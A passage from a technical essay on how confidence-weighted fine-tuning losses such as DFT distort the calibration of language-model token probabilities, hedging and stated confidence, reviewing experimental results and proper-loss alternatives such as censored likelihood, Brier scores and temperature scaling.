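| *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Hu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8 | 61.1 | 57.5 | 49.8 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | 16 | 66.4 | 55.0 | 57.4 |
| *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, Qwen3-8B | 16 | 57.7 | 56.0 | 56.7 |
| Hu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | 8 | 63.3 | 56.3 | 58.5 |

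DFT scored lower than log loss on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in all three studies, but higher on the Qwen3 models. Both kinds of fine-tuning scored lower than the original model in every row. DFT therefore does not always reduce variety relative to log loss, even though its optimum is sharper.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Wang and colleagues also varied k from 1 to 64. DFT did well with few attempts, but its curve flattened earlier than those of the other methods because it had made the model more consistent in both its successes and its failures. On average, 35.9% of single attempts succeeded after DFT, and 16 attempts solved 53.9% of problems. If every problem had the same chance of success, 16 attempts would have solved almost all of them. On the problems it solved at least once, the model succeeded in about two thirds of its attempts, compared with about two fifths after log loss and one third before training.

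Wang and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models with reinforcement learning, which can work less well when a model's outputs lack variety. This raised the average single-attempt accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base fine-tuned with log loss by 19.5 points, to 42.7%. The DFT version was more accurate beforehand but gained only 3.3 points, reaching 39.6%.

Pass@k doesn't measure calibration either, because a model can find many correct solutions even if its probabilities for individual tokens are badly wrong. PriFT-mass, a variant of PriFT, trains on a token only if the frozen model gives at least half of its probability to that token and all less likely ones together. In the treaty example, this rule excludes "Vienna", so its optimal probability becomes zero. Yet PriFT-mass had a pass@16 of 69.6% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, higher than any score in the table.

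### The missing measurement

The main results of these DFT comparisons do not include ECE, Brier score or log loss on held-out text. Li and colleagues measured a related quantity, the average probability of the target tokens in the training set. In mathematics, training with the 1 − p loss raised this average more than training with log loss did, and they took this as a sign that 1 − p fits the training distribution better. But minimising 1 − p maximises this average, so a high value can reflect overconfidence.

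DFT probably raised log loss on held-out text. The best evidence is Wang and colleagues' finding that it pushed the median probability of the least likely fifth of held-out target tokens towards zero. If those tokens had a typical probability of 0.001, they alone would add 1.4 to the average log loss, which is more than the entire average loss in the treaty example. We can't tell from the medians how much the loss rose, or whether ordinary fine-tuning would have given a lower one.

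A direct test would take fairly little compute. Researchers could fine-tune the same base model on the same data with log loss, label smoothing, DFT and PriFT, tuning the learning rate separately for each and running each setup with several random seeds. They would save checkpoints regularly, because confidence changes quickly during training and DFT may take a long time to approach its optimum.

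At each checkpoint, researchers would compute the log loss, Brier score and ECE for every token in a few thousand held-out responses from the same source as the training data. These metrics need only the probabilities the model already produces, so nobody has to generate or grade new text. Estimates of chance variation should treat each response as one unit, because the tokens within a response are not independent.

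Results should be separated by how uncertain the original model was about each token, because easy tokens could hide errors on the others. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned a probability above 0.55 to about 81% of the target tokens in its mathematics training data. If a model were perfectly calibrated on 80% of tokens, but had a confidence of 0.95 and was right half of the time on the other 20%, where the text could continue in several ways, its overall ECE would be only 0.09. Yet it would be overconfident by 45 percentage points on those uncertain tokens.

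Two additions would help identify the cause. Researchers could add invented sentences with known frequencies to the training data, such as sentences that say a treaty was signed in one city 50% of the time and in another 20%, and compare the model's probabilities with q directly. They could also run the experiment with a known share of wrong answers in the training data and test the model on correct ones.

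If the optimum of DFT's loss determines how models behave in practice, DFT should produce a higher held-out log loss than ordinary fine-tuning. The gap should grow with training and be widest where several continuations are common. If overfitting and bad labels matter more, DFT could match or beat ordinary fine-tuning, at least on material with one right answer.

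## Does the damage reach what the model says about its own uncertainty?

A language model can show uncertainty by giving different answers to a repeated question, by hedging or refusing, or by stating a percentage. Loss weights that sharpen its token probabilities reduce the variety of its answers and can remove its hedges. Stated percentages depend less on those probabilities. They are often badly calibrated even without reweighting, and developers can train them separately with a proper loss.

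### From tokens to meanings

"Paris", "It was Paris" and "The treaty was signed in Paris" are different strings of tokens with the same meaning, so Nakkiran and colleagues measure calibration over meanings. They draw 50 responses to a question, group the ones that mean the same thing, and take the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses mean "Paris", confidence is 0.7. The model is semantically calibrated if, across the questions where its confidence is 0.7, the largest group is right 70% of the time.

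Pretraining never scores the meaning of a whole answer, but the argument for calibration on single tokens also applies here. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, multiplying the probability of every response that expresses its most likely answer by 0.64, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, would lower its confidence to 60%. This would reduce the average log loss by 0.023 per question, however the model words its answers. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that confidence matches accuracy perfectly if and only if no adjustment of this kind can reduce the loss.

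The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find these adjustments, because they also have to be easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers rarer it has to change the probability of the first token, before it has settled on any wording. To do this, it must be able to estimate at the outset how likely it is to give each answer, but it doesn't need to know which answer is correct.

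### Where semantic calibration breaks

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence. Even models with less than a billion parameters were calibrated, although they got many more questions wrong.

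Post-training often made calibration worse, usually by making models overconfident. In one comparison, the base version of Mistral 7B and a version fine-tuned on example responses with log loss were both better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation. This method trains a model to favour one response over another and does not use a proper loss. *SupportCal* (2026) also found that base models were generally better calibrated than their post-trained versions on medical exam questions. Fine-tuning with a proper loss doesn't guarantee calibration, though, since plain log loss made several models overconfident on multilingual exams.

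Base models were also miscalibrated, in this case underconfident, when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems. On school problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts gave a different answer. Nakkiran and colleagues expected calibration to fail in some way, because a model usually can't predict its final answer before working through the problem.

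They tested this explanation by training a small add-on to five Qwen models to predict each model's own distribution of answers from the question alone. The models tended to be calibrated where the add-on predicted well and miscalibrated where it predicted badly, which was mostly with step-by-step reasoning.

### What an improper loss favours instead

The argument works for any proper loss if we change the kind of adjustment to suit the loss. It fails for an improper loss because the adjustments that lower the loss are no longer the ones that improve calibration.

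In this example, questions have two possible one-word answers, and "Paris" is right 70% of the time and "Vienna" 30%. The table shows the average loss for several levels of confidence in "Paris". The last column is the loss that Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) in effect minimises.

| Confidence in "Paris" | Log loss | One minus target confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
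| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.30 |

A model that is overconfident at 0.9 can reduce its log loss by becoming less confident. DFT's loss instead lets a calibrated model improve by becoming more confident, which is just as easy to learn, so training that is better at finding easy improvements makes calibration worse.

Weighting the loss by confidence can also affect when developers stop training. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that base language models are more consistently calibrated than image classifiers because their developers monitor the log loss on held-out text and stop before it rises. A developer who monitors a confidence-weighted loss instead may not know when to stop, because that loss can keep falling as overconfidence grows.

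### A calibrated answer, sharpened

Suppose a calibrated model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7, a second answer 0.2 and a third 0.1, and each answer is right that often. Confidence weights of the form p^α sharpen these probabilities without changing their order. If each answer is a single token, the optimum looks like this:

| α | Confidence in the top answer | Accuracy of the top answer | Overconfidence, in points | Accuracy of one sampled answer |
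|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (log loss) | 0.70 | 70% | 0 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 70% | 3 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 70% | 21 | 65% |
| 1 (DFT) | 1 | 70% | 30 | 70% |

The top answer is the same in every row, so the model has learned nothing new about the question. Yet a benchmark that samples one answer per question would show accuracy rising from 54% to 70%. This accuracy gain can't close the gap between confidence and accuracy, because both rise when the model chooses the same top answer more often.

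The gap closes only if the top answer is right more often, either because fine-tuning taught the model something new or because the other answers in the training data were mistakes.

Sharpening could even improve calibration where a model starts underconfident, as base models do when they reason through school mathematics. If 60% of a model's attempts end in the most common answer, and that answer is right 95% of the time, raising the 60% to 90% would shrink the calibration error from 35 points to 5. DFT's best results are in mathematics, so this case may be important. But on a harder set of problems, Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models were overconfident after step-by-step reasoning, and sharpening those models further would worsen their calibration.

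The 30-point limit assumes that the most common wording also has the most common meaning. Suppose 70% of responses mean "Paris", but 25% of all responses begin with "Paris", 25% with "It was signed in" and 20% with "They signed it in". The remaining 30% all begin with "Vienna". DFT sharpens the distribution over tokens, not meanings, so its optimum always begins with "Vienna", the most common opening. The model would then be certain of an answer that is right 30% of the time. This should be rare, because people usually word wrong answers in as many ways as right ones.

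### Repeated answers and hedges

Sharpening removes the disagreement between answers that would warn someone who asks a question several times to check for consistency. A model with a confidence of 0.7 gives an answer other than its top one in about 6 of 20 attempts, but after DFT has run to its optimum, the model gives its top answer every time.

Other methods rely on this signal. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) compared several sources of confidence for correcting how certain an answer sounds: the wording itself, token probabilities, and variation in meaning over 20 sampled responses. Variation in meaning improved calibration the most on all three benchmarks. If a model gives the same answer 20 times whether or not it is right, this variation does little to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

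Loss weights directly change how often a model hedges, because hedges are made of tokens. Suppose that, for questions of a certain difficulty, 30% of the training responses begin with "I'm not sure" and 70% give an answer straight away. The model hedges 30% of the time at the optimum of log loss, but never at DFT's optimum. If the shares were reversed, the model at DFT's optimum would always hedge. DFT can therefore make a model hedge too little or too much, depending on what most of the training responses do. Extra weight on names can only make the model hedge less, because it takes probability from wording that avoids a name.

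Unweighted log loss doesn't guarantee that a model's hedging matches its own uncertainty either. It trains the model to hedge as often as the people who wrote the responses, and they may have known things the model doesn't. A model fine-tuned on experts' confident answers will learn to sound as confident as the experts, with or without loss weights.

### Stated percentages

When a model states its confidence as a percentage, that percentage is text, so a weighted loss can distort it directly if the training data contains such statements. Otherwise, any effect has to come indirectly, through changes to the rest of the model.

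The confidence that language models state is already poorly calibrated. *BAS* (2026) tested five models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and found that the expected calibration error (ECE) of their stated confidence was typically between 60% and 90%. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites several studies in which post-training changed models' stated confidence, even when task performance improved.

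Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe to predict from a model's internal activations how often the model would answer a question correctly. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The two probes relied on nearly perpendicular directions in the activations, which suggests that the stated confidence depends little on the information about accuracy.

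Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to set how far to raise or lower the stated confidence on each question. On competition mathematics, this cut the ECE of stated confidence from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral 7B, from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen2.5 7B. So a model can contain usable information about its own reliability even when its stated confidence is poorly calibrated. It is unclear how much of that information would remain after DFT, because they did not test models trained with confidence weights.

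### Training the percentage with its own proper loss

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, fine-tuned models to state better percentages. The model answers a question and then writes a confidence from 0 to 100. The loss uses the model's probability for each possible number, written here as s(i) for the number i, and whether the answer was right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0):

Σ s(i) (y − i/100)², where the sum runs over the numbers from 0 to 100.

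They named this the tokenized Brier score. If the answer is right with probability η, the average loss is

η(1 − η) + Σ s(i) (i/100 − η)².

Training can't change the first term. The second is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to 100η. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, always stating 70% gives an average loss of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 100%.

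This loss trains the model to concentrate its probability on one number, much as DFT trains it to concentrate its probability on one word. This does no harm here because the number itself expresses the model's uncertainty about its answer. The loss requires only a check on whether each answer was right, not examples of correct confidence.

Li and colleagues trained each model on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, and tested it on new HotpotQA questions and four other datasets. The table shows averages over all five.

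| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 56.7% | 56.1% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 53.9% | 53.3% |

The gains were uneven. On HotpotQA, training reduced Llama's ECE from 0.480 to 0.041 but left Qwen's at 0.421. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on school mathematics instead, its average ECE was 0.148, so the skill transferred less well from mathematics to other subjects.

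Some of the improvement carried over to hedging. Li and colleagues asked the Llama model to express its uncertainty in words and had GPT-4o estimate the confidence its wording implied. The average ECE fell from 0.191 before training to 0.148 after, although it rose on one of the five datasets.

This kind of training should also be possible after DFT, because it depends on how often the model's answer is right, not on how much its answers vary. A model that gives the same answer in all 20 attempts could still learn to state 70% confidence in it. But the stated percentage would then be the only one of these signals to show the uncertainty, and training it would not bring back the lost answers. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) similarly distinguishes methods that train a model to express confidence from its own method, which reshapes the distribution of answers.

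### Can a calibrated model avoid false statements?

There is a serious case for giving up some calibration. The minimum error rate that Kalai and colleagues derive for facts without a pattern falls as miscalibration grows. It is roughly

the share of facts that appear once in training − δ,

where δ measures miscalibration. A model whose error rate is clearly below that share must therefore be miscalibrated.

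Under the bound, a low error rate requires miscalibration, but miscalibration does not guarantee a low error rate. For example, if a person's birthday never appears in the training data, a calibrated model spreads its probability over all 365 dates and is almost always wrong when it states one. If the model favours one date very slightly, DFT will eventually make it state that date every time. It will be wrong about as often as before, but asking it again will no longer reveal that it is guessing.

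If the training text always gives a date, a model that says "I don't know" is also miscalibrated, but it makes no false statement. Kalai and colleagues point out that such a model is easy to build, since it could look up a fixed set of questions in a database and decline all others. They therefore consider false statements inevitable only for base models. The effect on honesty depends on whether the probability spread over unsupported dates moves to "I don't know" or concentrates on one of those dates.

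Most benchmarks don't measure how well a model expresses uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under this grading, a guess always has a higher expected score than a refusal, so a training method that removes every hedge can look like an improvement.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9 and "I don't know" scores 0. If a calibrated model is 70% confident, its expected score for answering is 0.7 − 0.3 × 9, or −2 points, so it should decline. If a sharpened model is nearly certain of the same answer, the expected score based on its confidence is almost 1 point. If it acts on that confidence, it will answer and lose 2 points on average.

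### Repeating some of the facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, deliberately traded calibration for fewer false statements. They fine-tuned T5-small, an older, very small language model, on 10,000 invented biographies, of which about 28% appeared only once. For the last third of training, they repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times, which has the same effect as giving them a loss weight of 10.

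The share of false statements in biographies the model wrote freely fell by about 40%, while its miscalibration rose and stayed high. When asked for a particular person's details, the model was about as accurate as it had been just before the repetition began, but without the repetition its accuracy would have kept improving slowly.

Miao and Kearns attribute the drop in false statements to overconfidence in the repeated facts, which makes the model less likely to generate facts it has barely learned. The size of the drop fits this explanation. When 5% of the examples are repeated ten times, they make up about 34% of the training text. If the model reproduced those biographies without error in the same share of its output, and made mistakes at its old rate in the rest, false statements would fall by about 34%.

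The model generates more text about a few people it has learned well, which doesn't make it more honest or cautious and doesn't help a user who asks about someone else. Miao and Kearns warn that a model trained this way may produce the repeated facts too often.

The result also depended on the type of model. In two versions of GPT-2, which write from left to right as most current chatbots do, repeating examples late in training increased false statements, while repeating them early reduced false statements by 8–10%.

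### Learning when to say "I don't know"

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) combines loss weights with a way for the model to express doubt. Before fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers had it answer each training question five times. The share of correct answers was the question's knowledge score. Each example's loss weight rose with this score, from 1/6 for no correct answers to 1 for five. If the score was zero, they also added a special "I don't know" token after the correct answer in the training data.

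In three respects, the fine-tuned model became more honest and not just more cautious. On HaluEval, a set of general questions, it added this token to 56% of its wrong answers and 11% of its right ones, whereas a model that was only more cautious would add it equally often to both. It also used the token less often on test questions about which the original model knew more. When the researchers supplied a paragraph containing the relevant facts, the share of right answers with the token fell to 3.5%.

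The loss weights had a different effect, favoring the end of the response over the "I don't know" token. One or the other follows every answer. The token appears only when the knowledge score is zero, so its weight is always 1/6, whereas the end of the response often has a larger weight. On HaluEval, 48% of the training questions had a score of zero. If the model couldn't tell these questions from the others, the weights would lower the token's optimal probability from 48% to 19%.

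The researchers also tried equal weights and weights that favour unfamiliar facts. The shares of wrong answers in this table follow from the HaluEval scores they reported.

| Weights | Wrong answers with "I don't know" | Right answers with "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Larger for familiar facts | 56% | 11% |
| Equal | 74% | 22% |
| Larger for unfamiliar facts | 77% | 26% |

Giving familiar facts more weight halved the number of right answers that the model needlessly marked as uncertain, but it also left more wrong answers unmarked. Both changes would occur if the weighting simply raised the model's threshold for using the uncertainty token. The weighting therefore seems to have made the model less cautious, with little sign that it improved the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

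Reducing needless doubts may still be worthwhile. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that training models to admit ignorance can make them overly conservative. In the knowledge-weighting experiments, adding the token also lowered accuracy. Averaged over three datasets, the model was right 38.0% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 39.2% with the weights alone and 37.0% with both the weights and the token.

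## How can some tokens be emphasised without losing calibration?

Developers can correct a model's probabilities after training, or train with a loss that emphasises some tokens but is still lowest at the true probabilities. A correction can work only if different true distributions lead to different optima. Fixed positive weights and mild confidence weights meet this condition, but Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) and hard cut-offs do not.

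### Dividing out a known weight

With fixed weights, the optimum is proportional to w(x) q(x), so dividing each predicted probability by its weight and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives back q. In the treaty example, a weight of 5 on names changes the probabilities to 0.66, 0.26 and 0.08. Dividing the two names' probabilities by 5 leaves 0.132, 0.053 and 0.079, which rescale to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The same correction can be made before the softmax by subtracting ln 5, or 1.61, from every name's score, which adds almost no computation.

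To apply the correction, a developer has to know the weight of every possible next token at each step of generation. This is possible when each vocabulary entry has a fixed weight. A tagger that reads the rest of the sentence can give the same token different weights depending on what follows, so the correction needs the token's average weight given the text so far, which the developer doesn't know during generation.

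The correction also assumes that training reached the optimum. Suppose training moved the log-odds of names only halfway, so that the two cities have a total probability of 0.84 instead of 0.92. Dividing by 5 would reduce their total to 0.51, well below the true 0.70. It is safer to choose the number to subtract by minimising the log loss on held-out text. At that minimum, the average total probability of names equals the share of names in that text.

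### Temperature scaling

Dividing the scores by a temperature of 1/(1 − α) undoes the sharpening from a confidence weight of p^α, with α below 1. For α = 0.5 the temperature is 2, which means taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to sum to 1. In the treaty example, the optimum is 0.66, 0.11 and 0.24. The square roots are 0.81, 0.32 and 0.49, which rescale to the original 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

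This doesn't require knowing α. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data. The loss is a convex function of 1/T, so the best value is easy to find. However, if the model gives every target in the held-out set the highest probability, the fit makes the model completely certain, which is dangerous if the set was merely too small to contain an error.

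Mattei and Loureiro also prove that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the scores that never changes the top-ranked token. It therefore can't undo the effect of a weight on names that has changed which token ranks first. Even when the top token is right, temperature scaling corrects for the weight poorly. In the treaty example with a weight of 5 on names, the best temperature is about 3.8 and gives probabilities of 0.42, 0.33 and 0.24. This leaves "Vienna" further from its true probability of 0.2 than it was before the correction.

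The table lists the corrections for each kind of training, assuming training has reached its optimum. All of them end by rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1.

| Training | Optimum | Way back to q |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight w(x) above zero | proportional to w(x) q(x) | divide by w(x) |
| Weight b(x) from a frozen model | proportional to b(x) q(x) | divide by b(x) |
| Weight p^α, α below 1 | proportional to q(x)^(1/(1−α)) | temperature of 1/(1 − α) |
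| Focal loss | usually flatter than q | focal recovery map |
| Label smoothing | q mixed with a uniform distribution | subtract the uniform part |
| DFT | all probability on the most frequent token | none |
| Dropping targets below a confidence threshold | zero for some possible tokens | none |

Dividing by b(x) requires running the frozen model alongside the trained one, and it magnifies errors for any token with a tiny probability under the frozen model.

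### What no correction can recover

True distributions of (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) both lead DFT to the same optimum, with all the probability on "Paris", so you can't tell from the trained model's predictions alone which distribution it came from. Cut-offs lose less information but have the same problem. With a confidence threshold of 0.25, a model that starts at (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and one that starts at (0.6, 0.04, 0.36) both end at (0.625, 0, 0.375), even if each started with the true probabilities for its own data.

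A real DFT run stops before this point. If a model starts at p = q and completes k of the rounds that Hu and colleagues describe, its probabilities are proportional to q^(k+1), and a temperature of k + 1 would recover q. But in the same number of training steps, the model completes more rounds on contexts that occur more often or in which it starts out more certain, so each context needs its own temperature.

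Consider applying a single temperature to two equally common contexts. In both, one token follows 80% of the time and another 20%. The model predicts these probabilities correctly in the first context, but has sharpened the top token's probability to 0.94 in the second. The correct temperature is 1 for the first context and 2 for the second. The best shared temperature is about 1.6, which gives the top token a probability of 0.70 in the first context and 0.85 in the second. The model is now underconfident in the first context and still overconfident in the second.

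A temperature that varies with the context could avoid this, but it is hard to learn. *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (2026) tries to match a small model's predictions to those of a larger model, so that the small one can draft text for the larger one to check. Using one temperature per task helped, and using the ideal temperature for each token more than doubled the improvement, but finding that ideal requires knowing the larger model's predictions. Small networks trained to predict the right temperature achieved almost none of the additional improvement, and some did slightly worse than a single temperature per task.

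Even a single temperature may not work on new material. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) refits the temperature for every model and dataset, and defends this as a lightweight way to adapt a model to a new domain. That is reasonable for a model used for one task, but a general chatbot gets questions from many domains, often without a label that a developer could use to choose the temperature.

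### Weighting the position

Preventing the distortion is therefore more reliable than correcting it. A proper loss can still emphasise names, because a model with limited capacity or training time will make some errors, and the loss weights affect where they occur.

The simplest change is to weight each position by how likely a name is to come next, instead of by whether one did. Let e be the total probability the model gives to names. A weight of 1 + 4e then ranges from 1 when e is 0 to 5 when e is 1. In the treaty example with p = q, e is 0.7, so the weight is 3.8 whether the next token is "Paris", "Vienna" or "an". This equals the average weight in that context when names have a weight of 5 and other tokens have 1, so the position gets the same emphasis as before. Because the weight no longer depends on which token comes next, the true probabilities stay optimal.

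Training has to treat e as a constant (stop-gradient). Otherwise the model could reduce its loss by predicting fewer names. At p = q, an update without the stop-gradient would lower the scores of both cities and raise the score of "an".

This weight adds little emphasis to names to which the model gives low probability. If e is 0.01 and a name follows, the weight is only 1.04. The log loss on such a token is already large, but a developer who cares most about surprising names may want a loss whose emphasis depends on the outcome.

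### Censored likelihood

Economists who compare forecasts of large financial losses have such a loss. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2008), in *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails*, split each outcome into two stages. The first reveals whether the outcome falls in the region of interest. The second reveals its exact value, but only if it does. With names as the region and e as their total predicted probability, the loss is

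−log p(y) if the next token y is a name, and −log(1 − e) if it is not.

Every name counts individually, while all the other tokens count as one group. Diks and colleagues call this the censored likelihood score. In the treaty example its average is

−0.5 log p("Paris") − 0.2 log p("Vienna") − 0.3 log(1 − p("Paris") − p("Vienna")).

This is the ordinary log loss for a choice between "Paris", "Vienna" and anything else, so it is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Without the last term, it would be the loss on names alone, which is lowest when "an" has zero probability.

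Diks and colleagues tested a weighted log score and the censored score on 10,000 simulated series of 2,000 numbers from a bell curve. They used each score to compare the correct forecast with one whose tails were too fat, scoring only values below −2.5 in detail. The weighted log score rated the wrong forecast higher almost every time, while the censored score rated the correct one higher.

The censored score doesn't penalise errors in how a model divides probability among the tokens that aren't emphasised. *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* gives the example of a vase with one silver, two orange and three blue balls, and a player who wins only with silver. If silver is the region of interest, someone who believes there are one silver, four orange and one blue gets the best possible score, despite being wrong about the other two colours. Similarly, a language model trained with this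 score to emphasise names would learn how often a name comes next, but not which other words are likely when the next word isn't a name.

A smoother version fixes this. Each token x gets a weight w(x) between 0 and 1, and the loss when y comes next is

−w(y) log p(y) − (1 − w(y)) log(1 − Σ w(x) p(x)).

We can read w(y) as the probability that the scorer sees the token. Weights of 1 for names and 0.2 for everything else keep the fivefold emphasis. In the treaty example, "an" comes next 30% of the time, so its own log loss has an average weight of 0.06 and the group's has 0.24. These add up to 0.3, so the optimum is again 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The loss is also strictly proper because every token has a nonzero weight.

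It may be more useful to separate two questions, whether a name comes next and which name it is. The log loss on "Paris" is a sum of both parts:

−log e − log(p("Paris")/e).

Multiplying only the second part by 5 trains the model harder on telling cities apart, without pushing it to mention cities more often. Holzmann and Klar (2017) prove the general result in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*. The second part alone is proper but doesn't penalise errors in e. Adding any strictly proper score for the yes-or-no question penalises those errors, and the two parts can have different weights.

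These losses use the sum of the predicted probabilities over all names, which adds little computation because the softmax has already computed every probability. It is harder to define a list of names that doesn't depend on the text still to come. If a token can begin either a city or an ordinary word, a developer has to assign it one weight in that context, or mark names in the training text so that the context shows which one it begins.

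### Brier and spherical losses

Some developers want DFT's small updates on unlikely targets, because many of those may be mistakes. The Brier score offers a proper version. When y comes next, the loss is

1 − 2p(y) + Σ p(x)², where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Without the sum of squares, this loss would have the same optimum as DFT. The sum penalises concentrating probability on a few tokens, so in the treaty example the average loss is 1.00 if the model is certain of "Paris" and 0.62 if it predicts the true distribution.

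Its updates still depend on confidence. If a model starts with a probability of 0.98 for "Vienna" and 0.01 each for "Paris" and "an", the average update to the score of "Paris" is about 20 times smaller than with log loss, though 8 times larger than with DFT. Confident errors therefore last longer than under log loss, but they don't become permanent.

Shao and colleagues trained language models with this loss and with the spherical score, which divides p(y) by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. They first trained translation and summarisation models from scratch. The models trained with log loss learned fastest and gave the best results on all three datasets, followed by those trained with the spherical score. Shao and colleagues suggest that log loss benefits from larger updates early in training and from settings that earlier researchers had chosen for it.

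The order changed in fine-tuning. These experiments used LLaMA models from 2023, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions with example responses. The table shows the average BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, across four translation tasks.

| Model | Log loss | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 17.6 | 20.9 | 21.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20.7 | 22.4 | 22.1 |

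BLEU depends on which words a model ranks highest, not on the probabilities it assigns them, and the evidence on probabilities is less encouraging. Shao and colleagues trained a translation model with log loss, then fine-tuned it with the Brier or spherical score. This improved those scores on test data but made the log score significantly worse.

Two proper losses can differ in how they penalise a model that has not reached the optimum. The Brier and spherical scores hardly penalise a model for neglecting rare tokens. In an example from Shao and colleagues, one token follows 90.1% of the time and 99 others share the rest equally. A model that gives the first token a probability of 1 has an infinite log loss, but its Brier score is only 0.0099 worse than the best possible, and its spherical score is about 0.0001 worse. A short training run could therefore leave rare names and hedges with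 far too little probability. Adding some log loss would restore the penalty without moving the optimum.

*Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (Jiang, Zang and Yu, 2026) applies the Brier loss to a newer kind of model, which turns noise into text over many steps instead of writing one token after another. The generated text was more predictable to a separate language model than text generated after the same amount of training with log loss. Predictability measures fluency, but overly sharp predictions can also increase it.

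### Anchors and a final stage of training

A penalty for moving away from the original model limits the damage from DFT without removing its cause. Its effect depends on the direction in which the divergence is measured. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) distinguishes the divergence from the original model to the trained one from the reverse. The first penalises assigning low probability to text that was likely under the original model, while the reverse penalises producing text that was unlikely under it. Only the first becomes infinite when the trained model's probability for a plausible token falls to zero.

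In Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning, Zhu and colleagues use the first direction, the reverse penalty, with a strength of 0.05. If the original model has p = q, this penalty would move the optimum in the treaty example from 0.90, 0.03 and 0.07 to 0.99, 0.00 and 0.01. The reverse penalty does little to stop sharpening because a sharpened model stays within text to which the original model gave high probability.

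An anchor has a milder effect on a proper loss. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) adds the reverse penalty to plain log loss. If the original model already matches the new data, both terms are lowest at q, so the optimum stays there. Otherwise, the optimum lies between the original model and the new data, which may be what a developer with little data wants.

Another option is to finish training with a stage of plain log loss. Its optimum is q from any starting point, and it produces large updates where DFT has left a model too certain. A model with 0.98 on "Paris" would get an average update of −0.48 to that token's score. This stage would also show where DFT's accuracy gains came from, since gains from sharper sampling should disappear and gains in knowledge should remain. On a small dataset the stage would have to be short, because repeated passes could bring back overconfidence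 from memorising.

The closest experiment is by Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*. They fine-tuned 12 released models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on requests for one random number from a stated distribution. One version of the fine-tuning trained the model on the exact probability of each possible next token. The other drew numbers from the distribution and trained on them with plain log loss. On kinds of distribution left out of training, both versions reduced the distance between the models' samples and the requested distribution by a median factor of two to four. With the same number of training steps, the two versions did equally well.

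Changing the temperature generally didn't work as well. Even when Baldelli and colleagues chose the best temperature for each request after seeing the results, the original model beat the fine-tuned ones only for the smallest Qwen3 model. Some of the improvement from fine-tuning carried over to ordinary language. When asked 100 times for something like a random city or animal, Qwen3 14B gave a different answer 11% of the time before training on exact probabilities and 49% after.

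Perplexity on ordinary text stayed the same or improved for most of the models, so the training did not simply flatten every prediction. The clearest harm was in school mathematics, where accuracy fell. The training also teaches models to match a distribution that someone requests, which Baldelli and colleagues distinguish from calibration about facts. A model that samples dice rolls perfectly may still be overconfident when it answers factual questions about treaties. To teach calibration about facts, the final stage would need factual questions that the model sometimes gets wrong.

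### Checking a training run

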